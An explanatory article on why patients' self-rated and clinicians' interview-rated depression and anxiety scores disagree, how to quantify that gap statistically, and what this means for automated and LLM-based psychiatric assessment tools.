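# When patients' and clinicians' symptom ratings disagree, and what automated psychiatric assessment should do about it

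## Two ways of rating symptoms, and where software comes in

Psychiatrists, psychologists and researchers measure the severity of depression, anxiety and mania with rating scales. A rating scale is a fixed list of symptoms, each scored with a number, and the scores are added to give a total. Patients complete self-report scales on their own. For clinician-rated scales, a trained rater interviews the patient, observes how they look and move, and then scores each symptom.

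General practices mostly screen for depression with a questionnaire. Structured interview scales take too long for routine care, so clinicians rarely use them there, but drug trials depend on them. Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTS*, point out that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration judge antidepressants mainly by clinicians' ratings. Many patients have both kinds of score, and the two often disagree. The gap is the difference between the two scores once both are on a common scale.

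### A questionnaire: the PHQ-9

The PHQ-9 is the depression part of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Its nine items match the nine symptoms of major depression in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses. For each item, the patient marks how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) set the severity bands to start at 5 (mild), 10 (moderate), 15 (moderately severe) and 20 (severe), partly because those numbers were easy for busy clinicians to remember.

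A score of 10 is the usual cut-off for possible major depression. To test it, mental health professionals telephoned 580 primary care patients within 48 hours of the questionnaire and interviewed them without knowing their scores. Of the patients they diagnosed with major depression, 88% had scored 10 or more (the sensitivity), and 88% of the others had scored below 10 (the specificity). Negeri, Levis and Sun (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled data on 44,503 people. In the studies that used semistructured interviews by clinicians, sensitivity and specificity were both 85%.

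Those percentages can mislead when applied to a single patient. Only 41 of the 580 had major depression. Among the 48 people who scored between 10 and 14, the interviewers found major depression in 8, a milder depressive disorder in 17 and no depressive disorder in 23. Kroenke and colleagues also expected a clinician to rule out physical illness, normal bereavement and a past manic episode before making a diagnosis, and none of the nine items covers those.

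The same interviewers also read the nine questions aloud, with the same four answer choices. The interviewers' totals correlated 0.84 with the patients' own, and the two averages were 5.08 and 5.03. So a clinician who only reads the questionnaire aloud gets much the same score, at least among patients who are mostly well, but clinician-rated scales work differently.

### An interview: the HAM-D

Max Hamilton published the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HAM-D) in 1960 for depressed inpatients. The standard version has 17 items, covers the past week and takes 20 to 30 minutes. The rater scores nine items from 0 to 4 and eight from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 52. According to the guide *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2011), a score of 0 to 7 is normal, and trials usually require at least 20 for entry. Severity labels above the normal range are less consistent. The guide describes a score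 of 20 as at least moderate, while *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy* classifies 19 to 22 as "severe".

Each score on a HAM-D item has a short description, called an anchor. For depressed mood, the rater gives 1 if the patient admits to it only on questioning and 2 if the patient brings it up unprompted. A 3 means that the patient conveys it through face, posture, voice or weeping, and a 4 means that the patient conveys virtually nothing else. Above 2, the score depends increasingly on what the rater sees rather than on what the patient says.

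The HAM-D's origin on hospital wards still affects who scores high on it. Three of its items concern insomnia and none concerns sleeping or eating too much, whereas the PHQ-9's sleep and appetite items cover both too much and too little. A depressed patient who sleeps twelve hours a night and overeats will therefore score points on the PHQ-9 for symptoms the HAM-D does not count, so the two ratings can differ without either rater making a mistake.

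### The other scales in common use

Six more scales are common in this field. Patients fill in the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), the GAD-7 for generalized anxiety and the Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale. Clinicians score the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale (HAM-A) and the Young Mania Rating Scale.

| Scale | Rater | Measures | Items and total | Period | Common cut-off |
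|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Patient | Depression | 9 items, 0–27 | 2 weeks | 10 |
| BDI-II | Patient | Depression | 21 items, 0–63 | 2 weeks | 14 (mild) |
| GAD-7 | Patient | Anxiety | 7 items, 0–21 | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Altman | Patient | Mania | 5 items, 0–20 | 1 week | 6 |
| HAM-D | Clinician | Depression | 17 items, 0–52 | 1 week | 8 (mild), 20 (trial entry) |
| MADRS | Clinician | Depression | 10 items, 0–60 | 1 week | 7 (mild) |
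| HAM-A | Clinician | Anxiety | 14 items, 0–56 | 1 week | 18 (more than mild) |
| Young | Clinician | Mania | 11 items, 0–60 | 48 hours | 20 (trial entry) |

The evidence behind these cut-offs varies a good deal. *The Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale* (1997) reports 85.5% sensitivity and 87.3% specificity for scores above 5, from a sample with only 34 manic patients. Scores can also differ because the ratings cover different periods. Someone who had a terrible week followed by a decent one should score higher on a two-week questionnaire than in a one-week interview, even if everybody rates perfectly.

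### What each side can see

Guilt is a feeling, so a rater learns about it by asking. On the PHQ-9, patients rate feeling like a failure or having let themselves or their family down. The lowest positive anchor for guilt on the HAM-D is almost the same, a feeling of having let people down. The higher anchors are brooding over past errors, then believing the illness is a punishment, then hearing accusing voices, and the rater still needs the patient to disclose all of these. Hopelessness is similar, and both scales rate it together with low mood.

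For such symptoms, the clinician adds a judgment about whether they count. Vail and colleagues collected some of the conventions that expert raters apply to the HAM-D, such as separating realistic self-reproach from pathological guilt and leaving out insomnia that has an obvious outside cause. The parent of a newborn may truthfully mark "nearly every day" for poor sleep on the PHQ-9 and get a zero for insomnia from a rater who follows the insomnia convention.

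By contrast, a clinician can rate slowed movement and speech, which psychiatrists call retardation, without any answers from the patient. The HAM-D anchors run from slight slowing during the interview, through an interview that is difficult to conduct, to complete stupor. On the PHQ-9, patients must judge whether they moved or spoke so slowly that other people could have noticed, or were unusually restless. The DSM-5 criteria reproduced in *Beyond the Heart* require psychomotor change that others can observe, so patients rating this symptom have to estimate what other people noticed.

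Patients and clinicians also rate pressured speech, the fast and continuous talk of mania, differently. On the Altman scale, patients mark how much more than usual they have been talking. The clinician's item on the Young scale ranges from a patient who merely feels talkative to one whom the rater cannot interrupt. Speech is also one of four Young items scored up to 8 points instead of 4, and *The interplay of daily affect and impulsivity measured by mobile surveys* attributes this extra weight to poor cooperation from some patients. Many people in a manic episode have little insight (awareness of being ill), so the items based on clinicians' observations matter more.

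The MADRS scores sadness twice, once as the rater sees it and once as the patient reports it. Its designers evidently thought the two could differ.

### How much of a clinician's rating comes from the patient

On the HAM-D at least, most of a clinician's rating depends on what the patient says. *Multidimensional voiceprint feature assessment system for identifying the depression*, a study of children and adolescents, lists three items that raters score by watching: retardation, agitation and the bodily signs of anxiety. Raters score depressed mood from both observation and the patient's account, and most of the other items from the patient's account. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* also counts three observed items out of 17, leaving 14 that the interviewer asks about. The three observed items differ between versions of the scale, and bodily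 anxiety is an odd one to include because raters can't see a headache or palpitations. Retardation and agitation, the two clear cases, account for 8 of the 52 points.

The observed items also do little to separate one patient from another. In *A factor analytic comparison of three commonly used depression scales*, Seemüller, Schennach and colleagues (2023) correlated each HAM-D item with the total score among depressed inpatients in German hospitals. The correlations were 0.44 for retardation and 0.31 for agitation, both observed items, compared with 0.71 for depressed mood and 0.67 for work and activities. The observed items probably contribute even less in outpatients with milder illness.

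Raters can use sources other than the patient. *Fifty years with the Hamilton scales for anxiety and depression* lists getting valid information from relatives, as well as from patients, among Hamilton's main innovations. In the voiceprint study, raters asked family or ward staff about work and activities and took weight loss from records. A rater in an outpatient trial, who sees the patient alone for half an hour, will often have none of these other sources.

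One HAM-D item rates insight, and the rater adds 2 points if the patient denies being ill at all. A patient who denies everything will score close to zero on a questionnaire, but the same denial raises the clinician's total.

Although the scales share so much material, clinician and patient ratings are far from interchangeable. In Seemüller and colleagues' sample, the clinician-rated HAM-D and MADRS correlated 0.88 with each other, while the self-rated BDI correlated only 0.58 with the HAM-D and 0.59 with the MADRS. The 0.88 is somewhat inflated because the same clinician rated each patient on both scales, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

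### No laboratory test can settle a disagreement

In much of medicine, a doctor and patient who disagree can order a test, but psychiatry has almost none. Apart from certain proteins in Alzheimer's disease, no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker, according to Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), an article by a former member of the DSM's strategic committee. The large brain-imaging studies reviewed in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* report small differences and no single anatomical marker of depression. In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposed a process for bringing biological factors into future editions, which is a plan for finding such tests.

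Blood tests are the nearest candidate for an independent check on these ratings, but they are still some way off. Jentsch, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder*, measured 34 substances in the blood and urine of 160 people with major depression and 120 healthy controls. Their model reached an AUC of 0.81 in internal validation. (The AUC is the chance that a random case scores above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing.) When they built the model on two of their three patient cohorts and tested it on the third, the AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.72. A deeper problem is that the model learned to reproduce diagnoses that already rested on symptoms and interviews, so even a much better version would still copy clinical judgment and could hardly overrule it.

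Researchers usually treat the clinician's interview as the reference standard, but this is a convention, and the result depends on which interview they pick. Negeri and colleagues found that the sensitivity of the PHQ-9 was typically 21 percentage points higher against semistructured interviews, which clinicians conduct, than against fully structured ones, which lay interviewers read from a script. Neither a self-report score nor a clinician's score is the truth about a patient's symptoms, so calling either one "ground truth" is a choice.

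### Three kinds of automated assessment

The oldest and simplest use of software is scoring questionnaires. A program presents the items, adds up the answers and applies a cut-off. Its only input is the patient's self-report, unless someone loads a clinician's score for comparison. *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001) describes self-report forms and computerized versions of the HAM-D, and there is also an automated telephone version. A total from any of these is called a HAM-D score, which can hide the fact that nobody observed the patient to produce it.

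Other software predicts a score from speech or text. Researchers collect recordings or writing from people whose scores they already know, then train a model to estimate those scores from features such as word choice, pitch or pauses. Public collections of interviews, such as the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, let different groups test their models on the same people. The score a model learns to predict, called its label, can come from the patient or the clinician. In much of this work it is the total from a questionnaire the patient filled out. The voiceprint study used clinicians' HAM-D ratings. The alexithymia study, of people who have trouble identifying their feelings, collected both a HAM-D and a self-report depression scale.

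The newest systems use large language models to interview patients or to rate transcripts of interviews that a human conducted. Fewer published systems conduct interviews, though *Dep-LLM* (2026) cites one, InterMind, an interactive assessment that involves doctor, patient and family. Rating transcripts is further along. ADAPTS (Vail and colleagues) splits the HAM-D among 15 software agents, each of which searches the whole transcript for evidence on its own symptom and writes a justification for its score. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,602 recorded trial interviews. Its software transcribes each recording, sorts the talk by MADRS item and scores each item from 0 to 6. The software was trained on the scores of expert reviewers who listened to the same recordings. On 251 interviews held back from training, its total scores ranked patients much as the reviewers'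 did, with a correlation of 0.867.

Systems of this third kind turn the patient's spoken self-report into a score on a clinician's scale. They learn from clinicians' ratings or are checked against them, and can also use a questionnaire if someone supplies one, but they don't see the patient. Both ADAPTS and the MADRS pipeline work from text alone, without face, posture or tone of voice, yet the pipeline also scores apparent sadness. It can only infer that score from the patient's words, so its rating is closer to a self-report than the name of the scale suggests.

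## Measuring the gap between two scores

If a patient scores 14 on both the PHQ-9 and the HAM-D, the difference of zero is meaningless because the PHQ-9 runs to 27 and the HAM-D to 52. To get a usable gap, an analyst has to check that the two ratings cover the same symptoms, put them on a common scale, and estimate how much difference measurement error alone would produce. In the formulas below, the gap is the patient's score minus the clinician's, so a positive number is a self-higher gap.

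### Same days, similar symptoms

The first thing to check is the dates each rating covers. A PHQ-9 completed on a Monday covers the previous two weeks and a HAM-D interview that Friday covers the previous week, so the two overlap by only about three days. Ideally, both are done on the same day and cover the same period. In *Symptom Trajectories and Attendance in Face-to-Face and Online Psychiatric Follow-Up*, the HAM-D and a self-report depression scale gave different results, but both covered the preceding week, so the recall period could not explain the difference. The study could not rule out the setting as a cause, because one group filled in paper forms at the clinic and the other filled in electronic forms at home.

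Seemüller and colleagues note that the HAM-D and the BDI share only about half their symptoms. An analyst can compute a second gap from the shared items alone. If it is much smaller than the full gap, a good part of the disagreement came from the scales covering different symptoms. Scores from the shared items will be noisier than full-scale scores, though.

### Putting both scores on one scale

The usual method is to convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the sample's average and dividing by the sample's standard deviation. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* (Keller, Holtmann and colleagues, 2025) did this for 224 depressed adolescents, using their BDI-II scores and clinicians' ratings from a standard interview. At admission the BDI-II averaged 37.3 with a standard deviation of 8.7, and the interview scale averaged 65.3 with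 a standard deviation of 10.3. A patient who scored 46 on the BDI-II and 65 on the interview scale would be 1.0 standard deviations above average on the BDI-II and about average on the interview scale, a gap of about 1.0.

Z-scores treat the two raters evenly and work with any pair of scales, but they set both averages to zero, so they can't show whether patients generally rate themselves higher than clinicians do. They also depend on the sample. Four weeks into treatment, the adolescents' averages had fallen and their scores had spread out. The same 46 and 65 give a gap of only 0.5 when standardized against the four-week figures. Software that tracks a patient over time should keep one fixed reference sample.

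The residual method uses one rating to predict the other. The analyst fits a regression of self-report on clinician score, and the gap is how far the patient's actual self-report lies from the prediction. This suits a narrow question, namely how unusual a self-report is for someone with that clinician score. It does not treat the raters evenly, as De Los Reyes and Kazdin, in *Measuring Informant Discrepancies in Clinical Child Research*, showed with 389 children at a clinic for aggressive and antisocial behavior. Mothers and children each reported the child's symptoms, and the researchers subtracted the child's rating from the mother's in three ways:

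| Method | Correlation with mother's rating | Correlation with child's rating | Correlation with child's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.47 | −0.81 | −0.29 |
| Z-score difference | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.23 |
| Residual | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The raw difference reflected the children's ratings more than the mothers' because the children's ratings varied more. The residual was in effect the mother's rating, and it showed no link with age. Reversing the regression restored the link with age but removed the links with the mother's stress and mental health. De Los Reyes and Kazdin recommended z-scores.

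Their case is extreme, since mothers' and children's ratings correlated only 0.14. But at a correlation of 0.60, close to what Seemüller and colleagues found between the BDI and the clinicians' scales, the residual from regressing one rating on the other would still correlate 0.80 with the first rating and zero with the second.

Matched instruments avoid the conversion. The Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology (QIDS) has self-report and clinician versions with the same 16 items and the same 0 to 27 range. Both cover the past seven days, except that *The Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology (16-Item) (Self-Report) (QIDS-SR16)* (2020) asks about weight over two weeks. An analyst can subtract one total from the other to get the gap in points, including any tendency for one rater to score higher. In *Predictors of Symptomatic Change and Adherence in Internet-Based Cognitive Behaviour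 Therapy*, 690 people with social anxiety had self-rated and clinician-rated scores on the same scale. The scores correlated 0.86, and patients rated themselves 2.6 points higher on average. Converting to z-scores would have hidden that difference.

Matched patient and clinician versions of a scale are the best choice for a new study. Most existing data contain unmatched scales, for which z-scores against a fixed reference sample are the sensible default. Even with matched wording, the two raters don't have the same view of the patient. On the QIDS, psychomotor changes were the only symptom area where patients and clinicians agreed only moderately both in patients with psychotic symptoms and in those without.

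### Correlation and agreement

Suppose two raters score the same five patients on the same scale. One gives 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26, and the other gives 15, 19, 23, 27 and 31. Their scores have a correlation of 1.00, but the second rater's are five points higher for every patient. With a cut-off of 20, the raters would classify the third patient differently. Correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, even if it isn't the line where the two scores are equal. Automated raters can have offsets like this too, so a high correlation is not enough to validate one.

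Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, added a second objection, that correlation depends on how varied the sample is. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out with two kinds of flow meter, and the readings correlated 0.94. The correlation was 0.88 among people with readings below 500 liters a minute and 0.90 among those above, but it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well within each group than overall. Psychiatric trials have the same problem because they admit only patients above a minimum severity, which narrows the range of scores at the start.

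Their alternative plots the difference between each person's two measurements against the average of the two. The mean difference is the offset between the measures. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean difference, and these two boundaries are the limits of agreement. For the flow meters, the limits were −80 and +76 liters a minute, far too wide for clinical use despite a correlation of 0.94. The plot also shows whether disagreement grows with severity, in which case a single pair of limits would be misleading.

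The same calculation can be done for the QIDS. *Comparison of Self-Report and Clinician Ratings on Two Inventories of Depressive Symptomatology* reports on 544 outpatients with major depression at public clinics in Texas. Self-report was on average 0.3 points higher than the clinician's score, the standard deviation of the differences was 2.8, and the correlation was 0.87. The limits of agreement are therefore −5.2 and +5.8, so a patient who scores 10 on the questionnaire could ordinarily get a clinician score anywhere from 4 to 15. Whether this agreement is close enough is a clinical judgment, which Bland and Altman advise making before seeing the data.

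With z-scores, the mean gap is zero and the limits depend only on the correlation. At 0.60 they are ±1.75 standard deviations.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients, rather than from differences between raters or leftover error. It has two forms, and papers do not always specify which one they used. The consistency form ignores offsets, so the two raters above would get 1.00. The absolute-agreement form counts an offset as disagreement. In the example, the variance between patients is 40 and the variance between the raters' averages is 12.5, so this form gives 40 / 52.5, or 0.76. For the Texas outpatients the ICC was 0.87, the same as the ordinary correlation, as expected with an offset of only 0.3 points. Like the ordinary correlation, the ICC rises when the sample is more varied.

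Kappa does a similar job for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient is in remission. It corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Among the 438 Texas patients without psychotic symptoms, 83 were in remission at the end of the study by self-report and 81 by the clinician's rating. The two classifications matched for 416 patients, or 95%. But each rating put more than four in five patients in the "not in remission" group, so chance would have produced 70% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.84 before rounding. For response to treatment (a score at least halved), raw agreement was 88% and kappa was 0.69. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are good and anything higher is excellent, but these labels have no clinical basis. Kappa also changes with how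 common the condition is, so it helps to report the four counts from the two-by-two table beside it.

### How much of the gap is measurement error

Even two scales that measure exactly the same thing will give different scores, because neither is perfectly reliable. Bland and Altman's volunteers used each flow meter twice, and the repeat readings varied enough that noise alone would produce differences of up to about 49 liters a minute between the meters. The observed differences went up to about 80, which is more than noise alone could explain. The same reasoning applies to a patient's and a clinician's ratings.

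Let r_xx be the reliability of the self-report, r_yy the reliability of the clinician's rating and r_xy the correlation between the two. Both scores are z-scores, so each has a variance of 1. The variance of the gap is then 2 − 2r_xy. Each score contributes error variance equal to one minus its reliability, and if the errors are independent they add up to 2 − r_xx − r_yy. The reliability of the gap is the share of its variance that is not error:

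reliability of the gap = ((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

If both ratings have a reliability of 0.85 and their correlation is 0.60, the reliability of their difference is 0.25 / 0.40, or 0.63. If the correlation is 0.75 instead, it is 0.10 / 0.25, or 0.40. The difference becomes less reliable as the correlation rises because subtraction removes what the two scores have in common, which is mostly real severity, and leaves the errors.

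The noise threshold for a single patient follows from the error variance. *suddengains*, a paper on software for spotting abrupt improvements during therapy, sets out the standard test for whether a patient's change between two occasions is larger than measurement error: the change must exceed 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. For two raters on one occasion, the equivalent is

noise threshold = 1.96 × √(2 − r_xx − r_yy)

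With reliabilities of 0.85, the threshold is 1.96 × √0.30, or about 1.07 standard deviations. The correlation between the raters doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect the share of patients who exceed it. At a correlation of 0.60, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.89, and 23% of patients exceed 1.07. If the two scales measured the same thing, only their reliability would limit their correlation, which would then be 0.85, and 5% of patients would exceed the threshold.

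| Correlation between the two ratings | Standard deviation of the gap | Reliability of the gap | Patients beyond 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 13% |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 | 5% |

Even a gap beyond the threshold is, on average, larger than the patient's true gap. The best guess at the true gap is the observed gap times its reliability, so for an observed gap of 1.2 with a reliability of 0.63, the best guess is about 0.75. Multilevel models make a similar correction, and *Comparing raw score difference, multilevel modeling, and structural equation modeling methods* compares their estimate with the plain difference.

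Researchers often use a fixed cut-off instead. Keller and colleagues followed earlier studies in calling patients "over-reporters" if their gap was above 1 and "under-reporters" if it was below −1. At admission, 18% were over-reporters and 19% were under-reporters. The two scales had reliabilities of only 0.81 and 0.74 at that point, so the noise threshold was about 1.31, well above the cut-off of 1. Noise alone would have put about 14% of patients in one group or the other. The labels are also premature, since a higher clinician rating shows under-reporting only if the clinician is right.

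Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious the reliability problem is in practice. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, argues that before-and-after differences lose reliability under the very conditions that careful studies create, when instruments are sound and real change is modest. He accepts the counter-argument that differences can be reliable enough if both scores are reliable and the real differences are large. The gap between patient and clinician ratings is less affected by this problem, because those ratings correlate less than before-and-after scores do. In Keller and colleagues' sample, the correlation between the two ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.72 in four weeks, but the scales also became more reliable, and the formula gives a gap reliability of 0.63 at the start and 0.66 afterward.

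Mohiyeddini's complaint that most studies report neither the reliabilities nor the correlation is harder to rebut. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025) point out in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* that the professional standards for psychological testing already require a reliability figure for any difference that people interpret and act on.

### Which reliability, and whether errors are independent

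The threshold's accuracy depends on the reliabilities used to calculate it. A value of 0.85 is realistic for depression scales. In *Defense Mechanisms and Treatment Response in Depressed Inpatients*, the clinician-rated MADRS had an internal consistency (how closely its items correlate) of 0.85 and the self-rated QIDS 0.81. Raters who scored the same 15 taped interviews had an ICC of 0.88. But internal consistency leaves out differences between raters, and taped interviews don't show what a second interviewer would have asked. Scores from one sitting also share any error specific to that day, and Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond classical metrics* that such shared error can inflate reliability estimates. Inflated reliability makes the threshold too low, so measurement error can be mistaken for real disagreement.

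The formulas also assume that the patient's errors and the clinician's errors are unrelated. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* points out that this is an extra assumption, which does not follow from the definitions of classical test theory. It can easily fail here. A patient who has a bad morning may exaggerate the whole week's symptoms on the questionnaire and again in the interview an hour later. A clinician who reads the questionnaire first may carry its errors into their own rating. Software that rates a transcript of the patient's own words is at least as vulnerable to shared errors.

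When the errors are positively correlated, the two ratings look more alike than the underlying severities are. In the example with reliabilities of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.60, an error correlation of 0.30 lowers the error variance of the gap from 0.30 to 0.21 and the correct threshold from 1.07 to 0.90, and it raises the true reliability of the gap from 0.63 to 0.74. The standard formula would then miss some real disagreements. If the errors correlate −0.30, perhaps because a clinician overcorrects for patients who seem to exaggerate, the correct threshold is 1.22 and the reliability is only 0.51.

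The two QIDS versions correlated 0.87 in the Texas sample. With reliabilities of 0.85, the formula gives a gap reliability of −0.15, but a reliability cannot be negative. Either the scales were more reliable than 0.85 in that sample, which is plausible because its patients varied widely, or the two versions' errors were correlated. A study needs repeated ratings from both patients and clinicians to tell which explanation is right. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues describe a method, multivariate generalizability theory, that estimates the shared error directly instead of assuming it is zero.

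### Using the gap to predict something

The gap between two scores is reasonable for describing a sample or flagging a patient for a second look. It is a poor variable in a statistical model, because subtraction removes the information about how high the scores were. A patient whom both raters score at the bottom of the scale has the same gap, zero, as one whom both score at the top.

The bigger problem is that the gap can predict an outcome just because one of the two ratings does. Suppose relapse depends only on the clinician's rating. If the two ratings correlate at 0.60, the gap still correlates −0.45 with the clinician's rating, so it will also predict relapse. A researcher who tested only the gap would wrongly conclude that disagreement itself is a risk factor. *Systematic Review of Parent-Youth Discrepancies in Exposures to Community Violence* raises the same objection, that the gap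 alone can't show which report is responsible for an association. *Adolescent Loneliness and Social Skills* points out that a model containing only the gap forces the two ratings to have effects of equal size and opposite direction, which few researchers would assume on purpose.

Adding the clinician's score to the model as a control doesn't rescue the gap. With S for the self-report and C for the clinician's score,

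b × C + d × (S − C) = (b − d) × C + d × S

The coefficient on the gap, d, is the coefficient the self-report would have in a model with both ratings. *The equivalence of regression models using difference scores* shows that this holds for raw and standardized gaps alike. A significant coefficient on the gap therefore means that self-report adds information to the clinician's rating. That may well be worth knowing, but it isn't evidence that disagreement itself matters.

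Some researchers instead sort patients into four groups, according to whether each score is above or below its median. This is easy to explain but discards most of the data. Two patients whose scores differ by one point can fall into different groups, while the scores of a patient just above the median on one scale and at the top of the other count as agreeing. *Examining parent and youth experiences of familism* criticizes such splits for their arbitrary cut-offs and lost statistical power. With these splits, measurement error alone can also put patients in a "disagree" group. If both scales measured the same thing with a reliability of 0.85, about 18% of patients would still fall into the two "disagree" groups.

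A better model contains both ratings and their product, known as the interaction:

outcome = b₀ + b₁S + b₂C + b₃(S × C)

If b₃ differs from zero, the meaning of a patient's score depends on the clinician's score. For example, a high self-report might signal more risk when the clinician's score is low than when it is high. De Los Reyes later moved toward this approach in *Testing informant discrepancies as predictors of early adolescent psychopathology*, which argues that difference scores cannot be unambiguous predictors and applies models of this kind to 218 pairs of parents and adolescents.

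The full version, polynomial regression, adds S² and C². Without these terms, a curved effect of one rating can look like an interaction, because the two ratings are correlated. The squares also allow a direct test of the idea that any large gap is bad, whichever rater scores higher. That idea implies an effect of (S − C)², which equals S² − 2SC + C², so the two squared terms should have equal positive coefficients, the interaction should have a coefficient of minus twice that size, and S and C should have coefficients of zero. According to *Discrepancies Between Perceptions of the Parent–Adolescent Relationship and Early Adolescent Depressive Symptoms*, direct tests in family research never fully met the conditions for using either plain or squared differences. Interactions are usually small, so a study needs many patients to detect one, and a null result in a sample of a hundred or so rules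 out very little.

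## What gap to expect in depression and anxiety

In depressed patients, questionnaire and interview totals usually correlate between 0.4 and 0.75, depending mostly on how varied the patients are. A single patient's two scores can therefore be far apart. In psychotherapy trials, though, the two kinds of scale give nearly the same average result. There is reasonable evidence for both findings in depression, but much less in anxiety.

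### Individual patients with depression

Seemüller and colleagues had HAM-D, MADRS and BDI scores for 755 German inpatients. They used one randomly chosen visit per patient, so the sample mixes new admissions with people about to go home. They did not calculate limits of agreement, but the BDI's correlations of 0.58 and 0.59 with the clinicians' scales imply limits of about ±1.8 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, patients with an average HAM-D score of 16 would have BDI scores anywhere from about 2 (almost no symptoms) to 38 (severe depression).

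Measurement error explains only part of the gap between clinicians' and patients' ratings. Internal consistency was 0.85 for the HAM-D and 0.91 for the BDI, which gives a noise threshold of 0.96 standard deviations. About 3 in 10 patients would have a gap above this threshold, compared with 1 in 20 if measurement error were the only cause. Even if both scales were perfectly reliable, their correlation would be only about 0.66.

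Seemüller and colleagues also put all 48 items from the three scales into a factor analysis, which groups items that rise and fall together across patients. They settled on three groups, one made up entirely of 17 of the 21 BDI items and another containing most of the clinicians' items on mood and anxiety. Only the sleep, appetite and weight items grouped by symptom regardless of who rated them. Patients' ratings of their own sadness grouped with their ratings of guilt and indecision, while clinicians' ratings of sadness grouped with the clinicians' other items.

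They conclude that self-ratings may reflect a separate dimension of the illness, but the result could also come from how the ratings were collected. A patient who answers 21 questions in one sitting brings the same mood and answering habits to all of them, and a single clinician filled in both interview scales for each patient. Either would make items group by rater even if both raters were describing the same illness, and factor analysis cannot separate the two explanations. Treatment outcomes would be better evidence. In *Self-report and clinician-rated measures of depression severity*, Uher, Perlis and colleagues (2012) examined them in 811 patients taking antidepressants.

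Agreement was weaker in 108 patients about to start a multi-site trial of a videogame combined with brain stimulation. The conference abstract *Agreement and Divergence Between Clinician-Rated and Self-Report Measures of Depression Symptom Severity* (Rubene-Kesele, Dechantsreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations from 0.38 (HAM-D with BDI-II) to 0.55 (MADRS with PHQ-9). It gives no limits of agreement either, but these correlations imply limits of ±2.2 and ±1.9 standard deviations. The two clinician-rated scales correlated only 0.59 with each other, barely more than the MADRS did with the PHQ-9. Rubene-Kesele and colleagues describe the clinician scales as more consistent, but the two questionnaires correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.66.

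They also judged from scatterplots that patients tended to score themselves higher than clinicians did. This is weak evidence because they compared raw totals. Furukawa, Reijnders and colleagues (2019), in *Translating the BDI and BDI-II into the HAMD and vice versa*, used data from 14 treatment trials to match scores with the same percentile rank. A HAM-D score of 20 corresponded to about 32 on the BDI-II, so a patient whose two ratings agreed perfectly would still score about 12 points higher on the BDI-II.

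Giving both raters the same items doesn't guarantee closer agreement. The self-rated version of the MADRS correlated 0.54 with the physician's rating in *The self-reported Montgomery-Åsberg depression rating scale is a useful evaluative tool*, whereas two earlier studies found 0.70 and 0.82. The study that found 0.54 only admitted patients whom a physician had scored at least 30 out of 60, so nobody in it started out mildly depressed, which probably explains much of the difference.

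### Why the correlation rises during treatment

Furukawa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the HAM-D and the BDI before treatment and 0.73 at the end. With the BDI-II, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.74. Bukumiric, Starcevic and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of the changes in correlations between depression instruments*, reviewed 61 longitudinal studies and found that correlations between scales rose over time in 52 of them. Keller and colleagues quote pooled correlations between the HAM-D and the BDI of 0.56 at the start and 0.77 at the end. In their own study of adolescent inpatients, where the clinical raters were masked, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.72 in the first four weeks and reached 0.78 by 28 weeks.

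The correlation between the adolescents' and clinicians' ratings nearly doubled during treatment, but their disagreement hardly changed. The adolescents' scores spread out because some of them recovered and others didn't, and a wider spread raises a correlation by itself. Keller and colleagues' published averages, standard deviations and correlations give a rough estimate of the disagreement. With the ratings scaled by their four-week standard deviations, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.75 at admission, 0.75 at four weeks, 0.81 at 16 weeks and 0.74 at 28 weeks. The estimate is rough because only about half of the adolescents still had both ratings at 28 weeks.

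Other explanations are possible. Furukawa and colleagues suspect that some patients present themselves as better or worse than they are at the start of a trial and later feel less need to. Keller and colleagues think that adolescents may come to see their depression as a unified problem. The constant gap doesn't rule out either idea, but it leaves less for them to explain. Furukawa and colleagues also looked separately at the four trials with no minimum score for entry, and the correlation at the start was no higher. But those patients all had major depression, so their scores may still have covered a narrow range.

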